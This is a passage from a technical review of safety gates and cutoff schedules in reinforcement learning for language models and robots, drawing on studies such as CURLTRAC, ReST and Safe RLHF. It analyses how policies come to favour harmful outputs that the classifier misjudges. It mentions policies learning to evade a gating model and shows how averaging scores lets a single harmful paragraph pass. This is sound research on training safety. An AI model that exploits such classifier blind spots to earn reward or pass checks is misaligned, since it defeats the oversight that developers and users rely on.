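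Many of the false alarms mentioned particular groups of people. With the strictest filter on the training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Welbl and colleagues doubted that reducing high scores further would make the text less toxic to human readers. A gate with a cutoff of 0.75 would block mostly acceptable outputs from such a model, although the same cutoff may have been reasonable for the original model.

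A change in the share of toxic text can produce this effect by itself. Suppose that 20% of all outputs are toxic, and that half of the outputs at a certain score are toxic. If the overall share falls to 2% and the classifier still scores toxic and harmless text as before, only about 8% of the outputs at that score are toxic. Using different classifiers may also have contributed. Toxic text that both classifiers detect is the easiest to remove, so the remaining high scores are more likely to be one classifier's mistakes.

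Neither explanation necessarily applies to a reward gate. If every passing output to a prompt earns the same reward, the best policy leaves the proportion of bad outputs at each score unchanged for that prompt. The proportion changes if the reward also depends on something else, such as helpfulness, or if training increases some prompts' share of the outputs at that score. Alarms near the cutoff can then become more or less reliable, depending on which outputs become more common.

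Han's reinforcement learning runs provide newer evidence. His open scorer understated harm early in training but had almost no bias over the whole run, so it probably overstated harm later. This matches the direction of the drift in the detoxification study, where a given score meant less actual harm as the policy became safer. But Han's result concerns the average of all scores, not the alarms near a particular cutoff, and Agnihotri and Kapoor saw no such drift in their judge.

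Calibration can also differ between groups of users. Welbl and colleagues prompted their most strictly filtered model with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English, and sampled 25 continuations of each tweet. At least one continuation scored above 0.5 for 22% of the African-American English tweets and 14% of the others. Human raters found the continuations similarly toxic for both groups, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 and standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04. A single cutoff would probably block more acceptable answers to speakers of African-American English, and calibration figures that combine the two groups would not show this difference.

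## Moving the cutoff during training

The share of outputs that a gate blocks can change during training for three reasons. The designer may move the cutoff. The designer may retrain the gating model, after which the same cutoff value marks a different boundary. Or the policy may drift toward outputs that the gating model scores differently, even if the gate is unchanged.

To find out why the pass rate has changed, a designer can store labelled outputs from several points in training and score them again later. If the cutoff and the gating model have stayed the same, the stored outputs will pass exactly as often as before, so any change in the pass rate on new outputs must come from the policy. A change in the stored outputs' scores means that the gating model has changed.

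### A cutoff that tightens midway

Suppose a designer trains the policy in the four-group example to its optimum at a cutoff of 0.5, then tightens the cutoff to 0.7. The table gives the share of each kind of output at β = 1.

| Kind of output | Safety score | Reference model | Optimum at 0.5 | Optimum at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safe | 0.95 | 50% | 30% | 73% |
| Borderline safe | 0.45 | 30% | 7% | 16% |
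| Openly harmful | 0.05 | 15% | 3% | 8% |
| Harmful but misjudged | 0.60 | 5% | 60% | 3% |

About 90% of the policy's outputs pass the gate at the end of the first stage. Moving the cutoff to 0.7 cuts this to 30%, because only plain safe answers still pass. The untrained reference model would pass 50% of the time, so training at the looser cutoff has made the policy less likely to meet the stricter one. At β = 0.5 the pass rate would fall to 2.4%, and most groups of eight outputs would contain no passing output for GRPO to learn from.

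Raising the cutoff slowly would not make this drop more gradual. No output scores between 0.5 and 0.6, so raising the cutoff by 0.01 at a time has no effect until it reaches 0.60, where the pass rate falls from 90% to 30% in a single step. How gradually the pass rate changes depends on where the policy's scores lie as well as on how fast the cutoff moves.

If training at 0.7 continues for long enough, the harmful share falls to 11%, the same as if the cutoff had been 0.7 from the start. The formula for the best policy contains the reference model, β and the current reward, and earlier rewards do not appear in it. A simplified algorithm that adjusts the probability of every output at every step shows how the old cutoff's influence fades. During the second stage, its policy is

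$$\pi_q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q\,r_{0.5}(y)+(1-q)\,r_{0.7}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where the subscripts on r are the two cutoffs. The weight q starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by 1 − ηβ, where η is the step size. The harmful share is 63% at q = 1, 24% at q = 0.5 and 15% at q = 0.25. A weak KL penalty makes the old cutoff's influence last longer, since with the same small step size q takes about ten times as many steps to fade at β = 0.01 as at β = 0.1.

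In practice, training changes the policy only through the outputs it samples, so an output that an earlier stage made rare may hardly ever be rewarded. At β = 0.5, training at a cutoff of 0.5 reduces borderline safe answers from 30% of outputs to about one in 500. If the designer then loosens the cutoff to 0.15, these answers can earn a reward again, but the policy seldom produces one. Two runs of limited length that finish at the same cutoff can therefore end with different policies.

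Earlier cutoffs also matter if the developer replaces the reference model after each stage with the policy that the stage produced. The rewards from all the stages then add up in the exponent. One stage at 0.5 followed by one at 0.7 leaves a harmful share of 42% instead of 11%, and another stage at 0.7 only reduces it to 22%. The order of the stages doesn't affect these optima, so starting at 0.7 and loosening to 0.5 also gives 42%.

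### Tightening on a fixed schedule

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, tightened a safety limit while training simulated robots to reach a goal, press a button or push an object. The simulator charges a cost of 1 for each safety violation, and the limit, d, applies to the total over an episode of up to 1,000 steps. A safety critic, which is a network trained alongside the policy, estimates how much cost is still to come. The intended reward is piecewise:

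$$\text{reward}=\begin{cases}R & \text{if } C\le d\\ -N & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here R is the ordinary reward, C is the cost so far plus the critic's estimate, and N is a large number. Since this rule has a sudden step, Zhang and Guo approximate it by multiplying R by a smooth weight:

$$w=\frac{b^{d}}{b^{d}-1}\left[1-b^{\,C-d}\right]$$

With b = 3 and a limit of 25, the weight is almost 1 for most permitted costs. It falls to 0.89 at a cost of 23, 0.67 at 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. In tests with b set to 2, 3 and 4, higher values enforced the limit better but gave slightly lower rewards.

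The limit starts at η times its final value, where η is now the starting factor, and tightens in equal steps over e_max epochs. At epoch e it is

$$d'=\left(\eta-(\eta-1)\,\frac{\min(e_{\max},\,e)}{e_{\max}}\right)d$$

With a final limit of 25, a starting factor of 2 and a schedule of 100 epochs, the limit starts at 50, reaches 37.5 at epoch 50 and is 25 from epoch 100 onward. Zhang and Guo used the same final limit and factor but tightened the limit over 50 epochs. Each epoch had 30,000 steps and training lasted 10 million steps, so the limit was at its final value for about 85% of the run.

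They give two reasons for starting with a loose limit. The critic's early estimates are poor, so a strict limit would penalize many acceptable actions. Under a strict limit, the robot may also settle early into a safe routine and never explore enough to learn the task.

Across six tasks, the method kept average safety costs close to the limit and earned higher rewards than two other methods that roughly respected it. Standard PPO and constrained policy optimization earned more on some tasks but far exceeded the limit. Zhang and Guo also compared the schedule with a fixed limit of 25 on two of the tasks. The fixed limit gave much lower rewards early in training on the easier task, and significantly lower rewards that varied more between runs on the harder one. Zhang and Guo conclude that an agent may fail to learn an effective policy without a lenient early period. The schedule affected rewards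 much more than safety costs. Each result is an average of only three runs.

This comparison isolates the effect of the schedule well, because the critic kept learning in both versions. But the simulator counted violations exactly, so a loose early limit only allowed more violations for a while. With a learned safety classifier, a loose early cutoff can also reward outputs that the classifier misjudges, which the policy may then have to unlearn.

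### Tightening when performance allows

A designer can instead let the policy's results decide when to tighten. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, present such a method, called CURLTRAC, and use it to shorten the reasoning of language models. A response earns the reward only if its answer is correct and its length is within a limit, α. The rule sets the limit separately for each problem, using the N most recent attempts:

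$$\alpha_t=\min\Big\{\alpha\ge\alpha^{*}:\ \tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_i R_i\,\mathbf 1[C_i\le\alpha]\ \ge\ \min\big(0.5,\ \tfrac1N\sum_i R_i\big)\Big\}$$

R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the length in tokens, and α* is the final limit. The rule picks the strictest limit at which at least half of the recent attempts would have earned the reward. If six of eight attempts are correct, with lengths of 40, 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens, the limit is 100 because four attempts must earn the reward. It tightens to 60 once four attempts are correct within 60 tokens, and it can loosen again if results get worse. If fewer than half of the attempts are correct, the limit is the length of the longest correct one. The rule needs no extra samples because it reuses attempts from training.

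Tzannetos and colleagues analyse the benefit in a simple case. An agent turns left or right at each of H levels of a tree. Every path completes the task, but the cost rises from the leftmost path to the rightmost, and only the leftmost meets the final limit. An agent that turns at random finds that path once in 2^H attempts on average, and until then it earns no reward, so it learns nothing. A gradual approach first sets the limit so that the left half of the paths earn the reward, which teaches the agent to turn left at the top, and then halves the permitted set at each further level. The number of attempts then grows roughly with H³ instead of 2^H. With a tolerated failure probability of 10%, their formula gives about 2,200 attempts for 12 levels, compared with 4,096 for random turning, and about 10,000 for 20 levels, compared with more than a million.

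The proof relies on every loose limit rewarding a step toward the final goal. If the two best paths were on opposite sides of the tree, the agent would not learn which way to turn first from a limit that permitted both.

In the language-model experiments, the final limits were between 10% and 35% of the original response length. The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic word problems, with a final limit of 10%.

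| Training | Average length (tokens) | Correct | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 77% | 0% |
| No length limit | 121 | 91% | 0% |
| Final limit from the start | 5 | 61% | 61% |
| CURLTRAC | 3 | 74% | 74% |

The two runs with a length limit had the same reference model, KL weight and final limit, so in theory they share an optimum. The gap of 13 percentage points must come from how far each got toward it in limited training. With the final limit applied from the start, the policy earned little or no reward for a long time, and its responses became shorter only late in training. Under CURLTRAC, the average reward fell at first as the limit tightened, levelled off around 0.5 and then rose. Training without a limit reached 91%, so the strict limit still reduced performance.

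Tzannetos and colleagues also tested a schedule that tightened exponentially at a fixed rate. It worked well in simple environments where every task had the same final limit, but its results were inconsistent when each task had its own. CURLTRAC outperformed all the alternatives under the final limits, although the language-model results are averages of only three runs. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a similar method, ASRR, which penalizes length only after the policy reaches a target accuracy.

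Unlike a token count, a safety score can be wrong, and a rule that tightens the cutoff only after good results can then get stuck. Suppose a designer applies CURLTRAC's rule to the four-group example, counts every pass as a success and sets a final cutoff of 0.7. Starting from the reference model, the rule moves the cutoff to 0.7 immediately, because half of the outputs already pass at that level. Starting from the policy trained at 0.5, it stops just below 0.60, because only 30% of outputs score above 0.60. Most of the passing outputs are misjudged harmful answers, which score exactly 0.60. Further training at that cutoff keeps rewarding these answers, so the gate never tightens enough to block them.

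### Rising cutoffs on stored samples

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), a method from 2023, raises its cutoff on a fixed set of samples. In its "grow" step, the policy generates several outputs for each prompt. In its "improve" step, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on those that score above a cutoff. The developer can repeat the improve step with higher cutoffs, using the same samples and scores, before the fine-tuned policy generates the next set.

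In the four-group example, fine-tuning on answers filtered this way gives a harmful share of 9% at a safety cutoff of 0.5 and zero at 0.7, if it reproduces the retained answers in their original proportions. Reinforcement learning with a gated helpfulness reward gives 63% and 11% at the same cutoffs. The filter gives lower shares because it discards blocked answers and does not favour the more helpful of those it keeps. If a second cutoff, on helpfulness, were added to the safety cutoff of 0.5 and raised until only the most helpful answers remained, all of those answers would be harmful. Raising a cutoff on the quantity being maximized therefore concentrates the policy on high-scoring errors, much as lowering β does.

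Later work changed other parts of the method and does not measure the effect of rising cutoffs. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST for mathematics and programming by replacing the rising cutoff with a binary reward and running one improve step per set of samples. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) retrained the reward model along with the policy in each iteration, so both the samples and the meaning of a score could change. *ReST-RL* (2025) used rewards to select partial solutions. The policy then generated new endings for them and learned by reinforcement learning. This method outperformed plain GRPO and a version of ReST based on preference pairs on several coding benchmarks.

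*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with language feedback, says filter quality remains the main difficulty. It warns that a model judging its own outputs may amplify its biases over successive rounds.

### Gates that never refuse and requirements that are out of reach

A schedule that depends on results needs a test that the policy being trained can fail. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot on movements that became harder as it improved. The gate in this study controls when the difficulty increases and does not give a reward, but a designer who tightens a reward gate in stages must similarly decide when to begin the next stage.

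One skill required the robot to stand on one leg and lift the other. The gate increased the size of the movement whenever the average joint-angle error was below 0.25 radians. It did so seven times, every 41 to 44 training iterations, which was as fast as its rate limit allowed. But the robot had not learned the skill and kept both feet on the ground. The hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59° (about 1.03 radians), while the logged average error was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians.

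The average hid the failure because it included ten joints and the whole duration of the movement. If one joint out of J misses its target by e during a fraction ρ of the movement and the other errors are negligible, the average error is ρe/J. A gate with threshold τ then accepts any miss smaller than

$$e<\frac{J\,\tau}{\rho}$$

With ten joints, a threshold of 0.25 and a miss lasting 30% of the movement, this is 8.3 radians, more than a full turn. A safety gate that averaged harm scores over the paragraphs of an answer would have the same weakness. Nine paragraphs scoring 0.02 and one scoring 0.9 average 0.11. Bora recommends using the largest error instead and also checking the outcome directly, such as whether the lifted foot still carries weight.

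Bora also argues that a gate that gives the same answer at every check provides no information about whether the policy has the skill, because its answers have zero entropy. He recommends recording how often a gate refuses and treating a curriculum with no refusals as unvalidated. For a reward gate, a pass rate near 100% could mean that the policy has become safe or that it has learned to evade the gating model, as many of Cundy and Gleave's policies did. Adding known bad outputs to the stream would show whether the gate can still block anything, but not whether it can block what the current policy produces.

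A requirement can also be too strict for any policy to meet. In the same project, a gate required the foot to be off the ground for 50% of the leg's swing. When Bora ran the reference movement directly, without a learned policy, the foot was in the air for about 30% of the swing at half size and 59% at full size. The robot had to pass the smaller movements first, so it might never have reached the size at which the reference movement met the requirement. Bora advises setting each threshold no higher than what the reference movement achieves at that level. This is cautious, since a trained policy might do better than the reference.

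Before tightening a reward gate, a designer could use the gating model to score answers that people have judged acceptable. If none of the answers to some type of prompt would pass the new cutoff, there is no known way for the policy to earn the reward on those prompts. Bora's results come from one simulated robot and a single random seed, but the arguments about averaging and information do not depend on the robot.

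### Retraining the gating model

Safe RLHF combined a tighter limit with a new gating model. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues generated responses with the latest policy, had people label them, and trained new reward and cost models before running reinforcement learning. By the second round, the policy handled most of the original safety prompts well, so researchers began attacking the latest model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses.

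| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Cost model's accuracy at ranking pairs | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
| Cost model's accuracy on safe or unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| Penalty weight on large costs | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Accuracy on safe and unsafe labels fell by 11 percentage points after the first round. This does not mean the second cost model was worse, because each model was presumably tested on data from its own round, and a safer policy's responses to prompts chosen to defeat it are probably harder to classify. Testing the first model on the later responses would show how much it had missed, but the reported accuracies do not include this test.

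The same cost may also have indicated different levels of safety in different cost models. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues penalized the square of the cost model's outputs, which pulls costs toward zero. A cost of −3 may therefore indicate a safer response in the second round than in the first, which would make the tightening larger than it looks.

The limit and the cost model both changed after the first round, so only the third round shows retraining under an unchanged limit. In that round, responses mainly became more helpful and stayed mostly harmless, but the prompts and training length also changed. Dai and colleagues also used each round's final policy as the next round's reference model, so the effects of an error in an early cost model could persist after retraining had corrected the error, as in the two-stage example.

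Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that accept images and found the constrained training highly unstable.

Retraining can correct errors that tightening cannot. In the earlier variant of the example, where half of the misjudged harmful answers score 0.97, tightening the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 left a harmful share of 48% at β = 1. If the designer instead labels some of the misjudged answers and retrains the gating model until it scores all the misjudged answers at 0.20, a cutoff of 0.5 gives a harmful share of 11%. The designer can then loosen the cutoff to 0.4, which readmits the borderline safe answers and lowers the harmful share to 5%. The share falls because the readmitted answers are helpful enough to compete with the remaining harmful ones, and the looser gate produces no false passes.

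In practice, retraining needs labels for outputs that the current gating model confidently classifies as safe, and labelling only the outputs near the cutoff would miss these. The new model will also make errors, and further training may move the policy toward outputs it misclassifies. After retraining, the designer has to set the cutoff again, for example by finding the score at which the new model blocks the same share of a fixed set of bad outputs as the old one did. Tightening the cutoff needs no labels and takes effect immediately, so it is useful when the known errors lie close to the cutoff.

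### Loosening and sudden tightening

The clearest example of loosening in a language model again involves length. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, later raised to 16,000. The first limit was a sudden tightening that forced the model to compress its reasoning. Its accuracy fell, then recovered after roughly 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. When the limit doubled, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off. Raising the limit to 24,000 and 32,000 tokens had similar effects.

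The policy adapted to the looser limit faster than it had recovered from the strict one. But this result does not show what loosening a safety gate would do. The higher token limit let the mathematics model reason more, which can improve accuracy by itself, whereas a looser safety gate may admit false passes.

A gate can also loosen by accident. Bora's robot had reached a target speed of 1.7 metres per second in one stage of training, but the saved model did not include the curriculum's settings, so the next stage restarted at 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 iterations. The terrain difficulty also fell from 5.6 to 3.5 at the restart. A reward gate's cutoff can be reset in the same way, which changes the objective without causing an error, so a developer who plans to resume training should save the cutoff with the policy.

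None of these studies isolates the effect of loosening or suddenly tightening a learned safety gate on a language model. CURLTRAC's comparison applies the strict limit from the first step, not to a policy already trained under a looser one. Han used separate runs, each with a fixed budget. A direct test would start several runs from the same partly trained policy, keep the gating model and the reference model unchanged, and bring the cutoff to the same final value at different speeds. Labelling the outputs independently at the end would show whether the speed of the change affected the rate of false passes or only the time needed to reach it.
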